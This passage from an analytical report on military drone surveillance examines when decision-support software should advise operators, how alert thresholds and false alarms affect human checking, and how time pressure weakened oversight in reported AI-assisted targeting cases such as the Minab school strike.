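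The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because a tree that hides a truck from the operator also hides it from the software. If the software is still right on 85% of the confident images but is right on only 2 of the 7 that the operator gets wrong, it must be wrong on 5.5 of the 63 that the operator gets right. Disagreements fall from 15.4 to 7.5, but an operator who gives way in 40% of them loses 2.2 correct answers and gains 0.8, so the net loss is still 1.4. The 90% threshold also stays the same, because images on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the result.

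Shared errors hurt an operator who can tell good objections from bad ones, because the system then raises fewer good objections. At the face-matching rates, the total would be 88.8 instead of 90.5, hardly better than if the operator asked for advice only when unsure.

Shared difficulty can also make the software less accurate on the images the operator would ask about. Suppose 65 of its 85 correct answers are on the 70 confident images and only 20 are on the 30 unsure ones, of which the operator, working alone, would get 18 right. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100 if the operator gives way in 40% of disagreements on confident images.

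| | Software equally accurate throughout | Software weaker where the operator is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 81 | 81 |
| Advice only when the operator is unsure | 88.5 | 83 |
| Advice also volunteered on confident images | 87.1 | 83.8 |

The software's overall accuracy is 85% in both columns, but the better arrangement differs between them. If the operator could get 21 of the unsure images right alone, asking for advice would make the results slightly worse in the right-hand column. A buyer therefore needs separate accuracy figures for the images operators are confident about and the images they are unsure about. A supplier can produce those figures only by testing the software on images that real operators have judged and rated for confidence.

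Giving advice only when the operator is unsure and asks for it does not correct the operator's seven confident mistakes. Prompting the operator to look again could correct some of them without displaying an answer. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, published by a business school, describes an experiment in which an AI gave game players either the exact move to make or a signal to pay attention. Exact moves helped more at the time, but players who received them made more mistakes and took longer to decide once the guidance stopped. The attention signal led to stronger play in the moves that followed. Players with either kind of help did better than players with none.

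A prompt such as "check this vehicle again" could do the same for a truck. But if the only choices are military and civilian, and the prompt appears only when the software disagrees with the operator, it reveals the software's answer. The designer can avoid this by also showing the prompt for other reasons, such as a poor image, and on a random sample of vehicles.

### Help that comes on when the operator is struggling

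In adaptive automation, the system adjusts how much help it gives during the work, in response to events or measurements of the operator, so neither the operator nor a fixed rule has to decide when help is needed. This is meant to help overloaded operators who may have no time to ask.

The reconnaissance experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues compared this adaptive approach with fixed help and with no help. Sixteen people each completed twelve five-minute missions. With fixed help, automatic target recognition came on halfway through the mission. With adaptive help, it came on at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map.

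| Result | No target recognition | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between fixed and adaptive help was statistically significant for map changes and workload, but not for the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues take this as evidence that help works better when it responds to the individual.

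It is hard to accept that matching help to need caused the 15-point gain, because nearly everyone got identical help. By the researchers' own account, the adaptive rule kept the help off in only four of 64 missions, all of them easier ones. In the other 60, participants received the same help at the same moment as in the fixed missions. The result was the same when the researchers left out the participants whose help had stayed off. Chance or some unnoticed difference between the missions may have caused the gain. The experiment provides much better evidence for giving a busy operator target recognition than for the rule that decided when to switch it on.

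Parasuraman and colleagues scored target identification only before the software took over the task, so they could not tell whether participants would have noticed if the software had mislabelled a merchant's truck as an enemy vehicle.

That question is especially important for adaptive automation, because the help arrives when the operator has fallen behind and has the least attention to spare for checking it. The trigger, missed map changes, can show that an operator is overloaded but not that the operator has misjudged a truck, since nobody on the mission knows yet what the truck is. So the method works better for help with workload, such as keeping a camera on a parked vehicle, than for help with a doubtful identification.

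A newer version of the idea chooses the form of help for each person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes one such tool, Modiste, and reports benefits in experiments with real and simulated users. To learn which help works for a particular analyst, such a tool needs cases where someone later establishes the right answer. A UAV unit may have few of these, and they will mostly be the easy ones.

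### Operators who keep the task for themselves

Operators can also decide when to hand over a whole task to the automation, which researchers call task shedding. Lehman (2019) tested this in a surveillance and reconnaissance simulation for a master's thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*. Some participants had more reliable automation than others, and everyone worked with three amounts of information about how the automation reached its recommendations.

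Participants trusted the more reliable automation more, but they didn't hand tasks over to it more often or sooner. The extra information affected neither trust nor handover. Participants tended to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable, and even when doing so meant they ran out of time. Lehman suggests that the main task may have kept them too busy to use the extra information, and that they were reluctant to give up tasks in any case.

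If the same holds for UAV operators, a handover button may go unused when it would help most. The result also shows that a trust questionnaire is a poor guide to behaviour. A buyer has to watch operators during a busy hour to learn whether they will hand over routine vehicle counts under that workload.

Training or different wording might change this. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, published in *Management Science*, found that changing how a decision task was framed could reduce people's reluctance to delegate it to an AI. But rewording doesn't make the software more reliable. If operators were right to keep a task, persuading them to delegate it would do harm, so the buyer needs to establish that the software does the task better before encouraging delegation.

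Operators might also be less reluctant to hand over smaller tasks. An operator who would not let the software classify every vehicle in the village might let it watch one parked truck and report if it moves. That instruction is easy to cancel, and the operator can check the result at a glance.

### Volunteered advice for someone who supervises several drones

An operator with several drones must also decide what to do next, before judging any single image. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built software that volunteers advice on this decision. One person supervised six simulated drones as they searched a town for missing people. The person had to approve or reject possible finds reported by the drones, which sometimes broke down.

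To build the adviser, the researchers recorded people doing the task alone and generated about 1,000 slightly altered versions of those missions. They trained a model on these to estimate how an action will affect the rest of the search. During a mission, the software ranks the operator's possible actions and shows the best three, leaving out any it predicts will do harm. The operator can take one of them or do something else. Some useful actions depend on information the software lacks, such as the meaning of a written intelligence message.

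With the adviser, operators found 20% more targets and covered 26.2% more of the search area. The gain in targets is less certain than the gain in area. Its p-value was 0.04 on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and would be about 0.08 on the more common two-sided test, which also checks for harm. Operators reported practically the same workload with and without advice.

In this task, the advice seems mainly to have prompted useful actions that operators would otherwise have neglected, rather than replacing what they did on their own initiative. With the adviser, they changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times. Of those changes, 4.25 followed its advice and 2.5 were on their own initiative, about the same as the 2.25 they made without it.

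Placement on the screen also mattered. In an early version, the adviser's messages had a separate tab. Operators felt under pressure to answer the drones' alerts and often missed the advice. Barr and colleagues then put the alerts and advice in one list, in different colours.

Barr and colleagues report no trials in which the system gave wrong advice. Operators followed most of the recommendations, but without such trials it is impossible to tell whether they evaluated the advice or just accepted it. The advice was also about where and how to search, and a person still had to approve each suspected target. Following a poor suggestion to search the north side of a village first loses the operator some time, but accepting a wrong label on a truck puts a false statement in the log.

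Volunteered advice did badly in an older experiment with a similar arrangement. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated UAVs on a timed strike mission. Most were military officers or officers in training. Each person used one of four displays in two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and the other with 13:

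- a table of the schedule
- a visual timeline of the same schedule
- a timeline on which the software highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended delays to ease them
- a timeline with software that carried out the scheduled actions itself unless the operator vetoed them

In the busier session, people who received the recommendations had the lowest scores. The highlighting led them to rearrange the whole schedule, and they kept asking for delays while more urgent problems built up. Some recommendations solved one conflict but created another. People with the plain table never used delays to ease future workload and did reasonably well by dealing with whatever was due next.

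The MIT result may differ from the search-and-rescue result because the two systems gave different kinds of advice. Barr and colleagues' software suggested a few actions that the operator could take at once, whereas the MIT software warned of later problems that the operator could solve only by working out the effects on the rest of the plan. If this explanation is right, a prompt to check the truck now is more likely to help than a warning that three vehicles will need attention in ten minutes. But the MIT study had only three people per display, so one or two unusual participants could have produced its result.

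### Acting unless vetoed

In the same experiment, people who used the veto display had the highest scores and the least delay overall, and observers rated their grasp of the current situation highest. In the busier session they scored significantly better than the group with recommendations, but not significantly better than those with the table or the plain timeline. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier UAV study by Ruff and colleagues in which automation that needed the operator's consent did better than automation that acted unless the operator vetoed it.

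The MIT report's detailed results don't support its summary's warning that the veto arrangement led UAVs to wrongly destroy more friendly targets. The results count eight attacks on targets that commanders had already removed from the plan, seven of them in the busier session, and the four groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.878). The group with the plain table, whose members had to start every action themselves, was also among the worst.

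Each person had about five opportunities to make this mistake across the two sessions, so each group of three had about 15. If the true error rate were 10% with one display and 20% with another, the expected number of mistakes would be 1.5 and 3. An experiment this small could not reliably detect even a doubling of the risk, so it does not establish whether a veto is dangerous or safe.

Giving the operator only a veto raises concern because the action goes ahead if the operator is distracted, whereas distraction usually causes a delay when the operator has to start the action. Mitchell and colleagues place the highly automated modes of the Patriot system, which is known for its fatal accidents, at the veto level of automation.

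A veto also leaves the operator with more work than it appears to. In the MIT experiment, people with the veto display answered commanders' questions about as slowly as those with the plain table, even though the software carried out the routine actions for them. The researchers think people had to make a mental effort to keep track of events they were no longer directly involved in. A buyer who introduces a veto to free the operator for other work should measure whether it does.

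In surveillance, whether a system should be allowed to act unless the operator vetoes it depends mainly on what happens if the operator does nothing. Software can reasonably keep the camera on a truck or save the relevant frames by default, since the operator can usually undo a mistake. Reporting the truck to another unit as a "military vehicle" is riskier, because people may act on the report before anyone corrects it. It would be safer to hold the report by default, or to send only the image and location, marked "not reviewed".

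The log should also record "no response" separately from "approved". Otherwise, reports sent while the operator was looking at another screen will appear to an inspector as human decisions.

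## How sure the system should be before it speaks

Software that reports its conclusions unprompted needs a rule for when to do so, usually a threshold. For example, the software might score each vehicle on how closely it resembles a military truck and flag any that score above a number someone chose beforehand. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer military trucks but raises more false alarms.

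Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through the area around the village and only 10 are military, half the share in the earlier example.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of military vehicles flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Share of civilian vehicles flagged | 5% | 1% |
| True alerts | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| Military vehicles missed | 1 | 3 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 15% | about 41% |

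The software distinguishes military from civilian vehicles about equally well in both columns. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of decision, measures that ability as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ is about 2.9 at either threshold. A supplier who has cut false alarms just by raising the threshold has not improved the software, and a buyer can find this out by asking what happened to the detection rate.

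As in the earlier example, most alerts are wrong because military vehicles are so rare. At the lower threshold, detecting all ten military vehicles would raise the share of correct alerts only from 15% to 17%. To make half the alerts correct while still detecting nine of the ten, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%.

Buyers also need to know whether a false-alarm rate is per frame or per vehicle, because a truck may stay in view for hundreds of frames. At 1% per frame, a civilian truck would have a 63% chance of causing at least one false alert in 100 frames if the errors in each frame were independent. Errors in successive frames tend to be alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

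Overall accuracy is little use here. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats a common rule of thumb that an aid may be worse than none if it is less than about 70–75% reliable. In the example, the software handles 95% of vehicles correctly at the lower threshold and 98.7% at the higher one, but software that never flagged anything would score 99%.

### Acting on alerts and relaxing in silence

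Operators can depend on an alerting system in two ways, which testers have to measure separately. Compliance means acting when the system signals, such as turning at once to a flagged truck. Reliance, in the narrow sense used here, means relaxing when the system is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines it as accepting the lack of an alarm as a true picture of the world. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. An operator who no longer relies on silence has to keep checking the raw video, which leaves less attention for other work.

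Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested how missed failures and false alarms affect pilots' use of automated alerts in a UAV simulator. The pilots steered the aircraft through a series of waypoints, searched for targets and monitored four gauges for system failures. The automation sounded an alert when it detected a failure. More misses affected only the measures of reliance, while more false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. However, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) acknowledge in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the evidence for false alarms affecting reliance was statistically weak.

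In a follow-up, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the experiment and tracked the pilots' eyes. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups, and each pilot faced ten system failures. The first group had no alerts and the second had perfect ones. The third group's alerts missed one failure and gave three false alarms, while the fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

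| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy with a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
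| Camouflaged targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots who had experienced more false alarms complied less with the alerts, taking about four times as long to first look at the gauges as pilots with perfect alerts. Pilots whose alerts often missed failures looked as quickly as those with perfect alerts, but their viewing times show that they relied less on the alerts and kept checking the gauges themselves. They also seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets, though the differences between groups in target detection were not statistically significant.

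Busy pilots detected fewer failures when the alerts signalled nine in ten failures than when they signalled only seven in ten, and both groups did worse than pilots with no alerts. With about ten pilots in each group, the percentages are rough, and the reported p-value of 0.04 for the gap between 42% and 58% would be above 0.05 on a two-sided test. The difference in response times is better supported. It is also a concern for surveillance, because the slower pilots were slow even though about 9 of the 12 alerts they heard were genuine, compared with 15 in 100 at the lower threshold in the village.

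Dixon and colleagues then ran an experiment with many more errors. Thirty-two students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each completed 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them. An aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 but gave 32 false alarms. An aid prone to misses caught only eight and gave no false alarms.

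Participants whose aid was prone to false alarms accepted 35% of those false alarms. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts but took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for participants with a perfect aid. Participants whose aid was prone to misses caught all but 5% of the failures it did not signal, because they had only one gauge to watch. An operator watching a whole village cannot check so thoroughly for what the system has missed.

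False alarms also made participants worse at the joystick task before any alert had sounded, and Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage reliance as well as compliance. But participants may have been watching the gauge to prepare for an alert. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start, so they had reason to prepare even if they could fully trust the aid's silence. The researchers doubt this explanation because preparation should have made responses faster, but participants might still have needed extra time to check such a difficult gauge.

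In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) studied a task closer to image analysis, in which automation searched for military targets alongside the UAV operator. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary of this research, false alarms disrupted the operators' other work at least as much as misses did.

False alarms might do more damage than misses partly because people notice them more easily. An operator who checks a false alarm sees the error at once, but may never discover a miss. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (*Human Factors*, 2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Compliance was higher with the aid prone to misses, and reliance was higher with the aid prone to false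 alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both.

A trust questionnaire would therefore have shown equal damage to trust in the two aids, although people were using them differently. The equal loss of trust also suggests that the visibility of errors explains part of the harm that earlier studies attributed to false alarms, and visibility may help explain why the literature disagrees. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses, the opposite of what one would expect from the UAV studies. Surveillance operators' trust may likewise depend more on the errors they see than on the errors the software makes.

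### "Possible" and "likely"

A graded alert uses two thresholds. Suppose the display marks a vehicle "likely military" if it passes the higher threshold in the example, and "possible military" if it passes only the lower one. The 58.5 alerts then divide as follows:

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely military" | 7 | 9.9 | about 41% |
| "Possible military" | 2 | 39.6 | about 5% |

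Grading lets the operator start with 17 alerts that contain seven of the nine detectable trucks. But "likely" is the wrong word for an alert that is false more often than true. If the same software were used where a tenth of the vehicles are military, a "likely" alert would be right 89% of the time. Neutral names such as "strong match" and "weak match" would be safer, because they describe the resemblance, which is what the software measures. A graded alert is a coarse form of the confidence figure on a label and has the same weakness when the base rate changes.

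The operator also needs time to look at the weak matches. If operators learn to ignore them, the system works as though it had only the higher threshold, but with 40 extra marks cluttering the screen.

In a dissertation on alerts for traffic conflicts, Colcombe compared three-stage alerts with ordinary two-stage ones. Aids with more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks, and adding a stage did not offset the harm from a lower threshold. Sounds drew attention quickly to the conflict and away from the other tasks. A UAV system could therefore mark weak matches quietly or list them for later review, and reserve sound for strong matches. Colcombe's result is a reason to test such a design before assuming that graded alerts make a low threshold harmless.

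### What an unmarked truck means

As in the earlier example, operators have good reason to assume that an unmarked vehicle is not military. Only about 1 unmarked vehicle in 940 is military at the lower threshold, and about 1 in 330 at the higher one. But those figures hold only if the software examined every vehicle.

Suppose cloud or a steep camera angle kept the software from processing a fifth of the vehicles. It examined 800, including eight military ones, and missed 0.8 of those on average at the lower threshold. The other 200 included two military vehicles, which it could not flag. About 70% of the unmarked military vehicles are then in the unprocessed fifth. An unmarked vehicle there is about nine times as likely to be military as one the software examined and left unmarked, but the two look the same on an ordinary screen. The difference would be greater if military drivers prefer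 to park under trees, where the software works badly.

Shading the unprocessed ground deals with only some of the reasons for a missing mark, and the others need their own signs:

| Why the truck has no mark | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| The software examined it, and its score fell below the threshold | A thin outline around every examined vehicle, available at a keypress |
| The software processed the area but did not detect a vehicle | No outline on that truck in the same view |
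| The software did not process that part of the picture | Shading over the area |
| The software processed the area before the truck arrived | The time of the last analysis, with shading that returns as it gets old |
| The software does not look for that class | A short list of the classes it is looking for |
| The software has stopped working | A count of vehicles examined in the last minute |

The count is better than a green "system on" light, which might stay lit after the analysis has frozen. A green tick beside an examined truck would be a mistake, because operators could read it as clearance. The outline should mean only that the software has examined the truck.

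The same distinctions belong in the report. "No military vehicles in the village" is a much stronger claim than "software flagged no military vehicles; northern third not analysed". If the operator searched the northern third by eye, the report should include that too.

### Which mistake costs more

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" common in safety-related work. Designers set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are then false, and people may start to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

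A low threshold can still be right. For the pharmacists, a false alarm about a pill may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong drug. But in surveillance, a false alarm can also endanger someone if the operator doesn't catch it.

For the village, the cost of lowering the threshold is

false alerts per extra military vehicle found = (rise in false-alarm rate × civilian share) ÷ (rise in detection rate × military share)

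which is (0.04 × 0.99) ÷ (0.20 × 0.01), or about 20. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if missing a military vehicle does at least 20 times as much harm as a false alert. Where a tenth of the vehicles are military, the ratio falls to 1.8. A threshold that suits a convoy route near the front could be badly wrong for a market town.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the operator does next. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the operator correctly confirms 80% of flagged military vehicles but wrongly confirms 20% of flagged civilian ones. The lower threshold then produces 7.2 correct reports and 9.9 civilian vehicles reported as military, while the higher threshold produces 5.6 correct reports and about 2 wrong ones. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 1.6 correct reports and about 8 false ones. This may seem safer for the troops who depend on the reports, but it endangers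 the drivers of those eight civilian vehicles.

Even this estimate favours the lower threshold, because it assumes operators check the fifty-eighth alert as carefully as the first. If extra false alarms make them as slow as the student pilots, the benefit of the two extra detections may disappear.

The designer can set different thresholds for different outputs. A faint "object here" marker could have a low threshold, since a false one takes the operator only a glance to check. A "military truck" label needs a higher threshold. If the system sends reports by default, its threshold for doing so should be higher still.

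### Who sets the threshold

Dixon and colleagues note that the system's designer usually sets the threshold. A designer can measure how detections and false alarms change with the threshold, but doesn't know how common military vehicles will be around a particular village and has no authority to decide how many wrongly reported civilians are acceptable for each truck found. The supplier should provide results across the full range of thresholds, and the commander responsible for the mission should choose the setting with advice from analysts who know the area.

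Operators know best when alerts are overwhelming them, so they need a quick way to ask for a change. Letting each operator adjust the threshold alone is riskier. In a simulation of an agricultural vehicle, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* found that people judged an aid less reliable when its errors were more recent. An operator who has just dealt with three false alarms might raise the threshold for the rest of the shift, and the next operator might assume from the lack of alerts that little is happening. The log should record the threshold used for each alert and who set it.

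Operators also need to know when the setting changes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 novices to find mines in sonar images with the help of automatic target recognition. The software classified 83% of the images correctly at both settings. One setting gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines, and the other gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Half the participants learnt from a script which setting their "commander" had chosen.

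Participants who did not know the software's setting reported mines more readily when the software did so, although mines were no more common. Participants who knew the setting hardly changed how readily they reported mines, and they trusted the software more. Knowing the setting did not make people significantly better at telling mines from other objects. Participants scored 81% and 82% with the software and 84% in their second session without it, so the software did not seem to help much either.

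The script contained a mistake that is easy to make in a real briefing. It gave participants false-alarm rates of 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those were percentages of the mine-free images, which made up half the total. False alarms occurred in 12% or 6% of all trials.

Operators would probably find it more useful to know what percentage of alerts are right. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research examine this figure, because other work indicates that people are especially sensitive to it when targets are rare. In their experiment, half the images contained a mine, and alerts were right 87% of the time at the setting with fewer false alarms and 79% at the setting with more. If one image in 100 contained a mine, the same software's alerts would be right about 6% of the time at the first setting and 4% at the second.

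At the lower threshold, the screen could show that about 15 in 100 alerts in the village are correct. If nobody knows whether 1% or 2% of the local vehicles are military, the screen should show the range, 15 to 27 in 100.

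## How much time each decision needs

The threshold also affects how long the operator can spend on each vehicle. Suppose the software flags 300 vehicles as military in an eight-hour shift, and the operator has to approve or reject each one. That leaves 96 seconds per vehicle. An independent look might take four minutes, because the operator has to find earlier frames, zoom in and perhaps wait for a view from another side. At that rate the operator can judge only 120 of the 300. The unit must leave the other 180 waiting, drop them or approve them without examination.

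An otherwise good interface can still fail if the operator has too little time to use it. For example, putting the original frames one click away does not help an operator who has no time to open them.

In practice, the operator has less than 96 seconds for each nomination. If breaks, handovers and the text chat take up 90 minutes of the shift, each nomination gets 78 seconds, and the operator can properly judge about 97 of them. The veterinary radiologists in the X-ray study typically took about two and a half minutes per image.

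### What each policy does to error

Suppose half the nominated vehicles are military. As in earlier examples, an operator with enough time confirms 80% of the military vehicles and wrongly confirms 20% of the civilian ones. With only 96 seconds, the same operator confirms 70% of the military vehicles and 40% of the civilian ones. All these rates are invented, and the table assumes the 120 vehicles the operator examines are a random selection.

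| Policy | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported as military | Military vehicles not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 120, leave 180 waiting | 48 | 12 | 102, of which 90 are in the queue |
| Judge 120, drop 180 | 48 | 12 | 102 |
| Judge 120, approve 180 unexamined | 138 | 102 | 12 |
| Give all 300 vehicles 96 seconds | 105 | 60 | 45 |
| Add operators and give all 300 four minutes | 120 | 30 | 30 |

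An operator who approves the remainder without examining it finds the most military vehicles, so this approach looks best on a chart that shows only how many were found. But the operator also reports 102 civilian vehicles as military, including 90 that nobody has looked at.

Waiting produces few false reports, but the queue grows by 180 vehicles every shift. After five shifts it holds 900, which is seven and a half shifts' work. By then, most of the trucks in it will have driven away.

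If the unit has to drop nominations, it should drop the weakest matches, which amounts to raising the threshold. Dropping nominations at random loses 90 of the 150 military vehicles. The log should mark the dropped vehicles "not reviewed", because a reader could otherwise assume that someone had judged them civilian.

When operators don't have enough time for every decision, whether it is better to rush them all or skip some depends on how quickly the operators' accuracy falls as time runs short. The buyer has to measure this with real operators, since the supplier's accuracy figures cover only the software.

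The number of operators needed for a full look at everything is

operators = nominations × minutes per look ÷ minutes available per operator

which is 300 × 4 ÷ 480, or 2.5. It rises to just over three if 90 minutes of each shift go on other work. A buyer who expects detection software to save staff should do this calculation first, and repeat it after any upgrade that produces more nominations.

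An operator who can keep up with the daily average can also fall behind during a rush. At four minutes per vehicle, an operator can judge 15 an hour. Suppose that 10 normally arrive each hour, but 40 arrive between six and seven in the evening. At seven o'clock 25 are waiting, and the queue then shrinks by only five an hour, so it does not clear until midnight. The village truck may wait for hours even though the operator has spare capacity in a normal hour.

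Some vehicles need less than four minutes. If 220 of the 300 were obvious after one minute, the operator would have 260 minutes left, enough for a four-minute look at 65 of the other 80. Operators therefore need to be free to spend longer on some vehicles than on others, which a countdown on every nomination would prevent.

### What a 30-second limit did

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested the effect of a time limit in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from January 2026. Participants solved seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

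In the second of three experiments, 485 people could consult a chatbot on every puzzle except one. The researchers set it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. They gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 as long as they liked.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
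| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Correct answers with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Correct answers without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. However, Gupta (2026) writes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. That figure comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of cases from all three experiments in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

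Their results imply that, without the time limit, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer in about 76% of those cases, found the right answer in about 18% and gave some other wrong answer in about 6%. With the limit, the shares were about 80%, 6% and 14%. (The 80% is higher than the 72.3% in the table, perhaps because the pooled analysis left out unanswered puzzles.) The odds of following the chatbot rather than correctly overriding it therefore rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, mainly because people who rejected the advice were less likely to find the right answer. The share of people who followed it rose by only about four points. The odds ratio is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88.

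If the only choices are "military" and "civilian", an operator who rejects a wrong label is left with the right one, but an operator who has to name a truck's model can reject a wrong label and still choose another wrong one.

The fall in accuracy matters more for surveillance. In this experiment, the time limit lowered people's accuracy by 13 percentage points when they could use the chatbot and by 14 when they could not. A unit that gives operators less time for each look may therefore weaken its human check even if the operators become no more deferential.

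The task is very different from UAV work. A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas an operator looking at a half-hidden truck may have to wait for another view. The participants used the chatbot for one session, had to ask for its advice and, in this experiment, earned nothing extra for correct answers. Because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, some people who appeared to follow it would have given the same answer alone. Shaw, interviewed by Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, says the experiments cleanly demonstrate the phenomenon but don't fully map how people use AI.

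In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice in 42.3% of cases, compared with 20.0% for the others. UAV operators seldom find out so quickly whether they identified a truck correctly.

### Tempo in the 2026 war with Iran

The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Maven combines satellite images and other intelligence for planners and commanders. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says AI helped staff process information quickly while people made the final decisions about what to attack. His statement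 addresses who approved the attacks but doesn't establish how long anyone spent on the evidence.

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, this left roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is 24 hours divided by the number of targets, so it describes the average time per decision only if one person handled every target in turn. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had an average of 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Some decisions could also have taken much less than 86 seconds. Only logs of the individual reviews could show how long each decision took.

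### What investigators have attributed to AI at Minab

A strike on that first day, 28 February, hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published the results by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the investigators' findings therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

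According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, those officials told Bloomberg that faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI had all contributed to the strike. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

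The central error seems to predate the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. Satellite images showed separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

The available reports do not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself, or even that Maven nominated it. EconoTimes' summary of the Bloomberg report says that Maven recommended the site, but a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming this, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision, but his opinion does not show what that person checked.

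Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

In a separate report, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. This finding doesn't settle what Maven contributed.

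If the officials' account is right, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current, although Palantir says checking this was not its responsibility. Their mistake would resemble an operator's trust in a truck that the system has not marked. Haste would have made the mistake harder to catch, because comparing recent images with the database entry takes time. This is an inference from press reports, and the published investigation could contradict it. Minab was a fixed site in a database, so the case is weak evidence of how operators judge live drone video.

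### Gaza, Ukraine and a Chinese ship

The Israeli magazine +972 reported that in the early days of the Gaza war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's nominations. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that, by this account, the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Early press reports also described officers spending only seconds on each nomination, but Kahn and colleagues think that claim is probably wrong.

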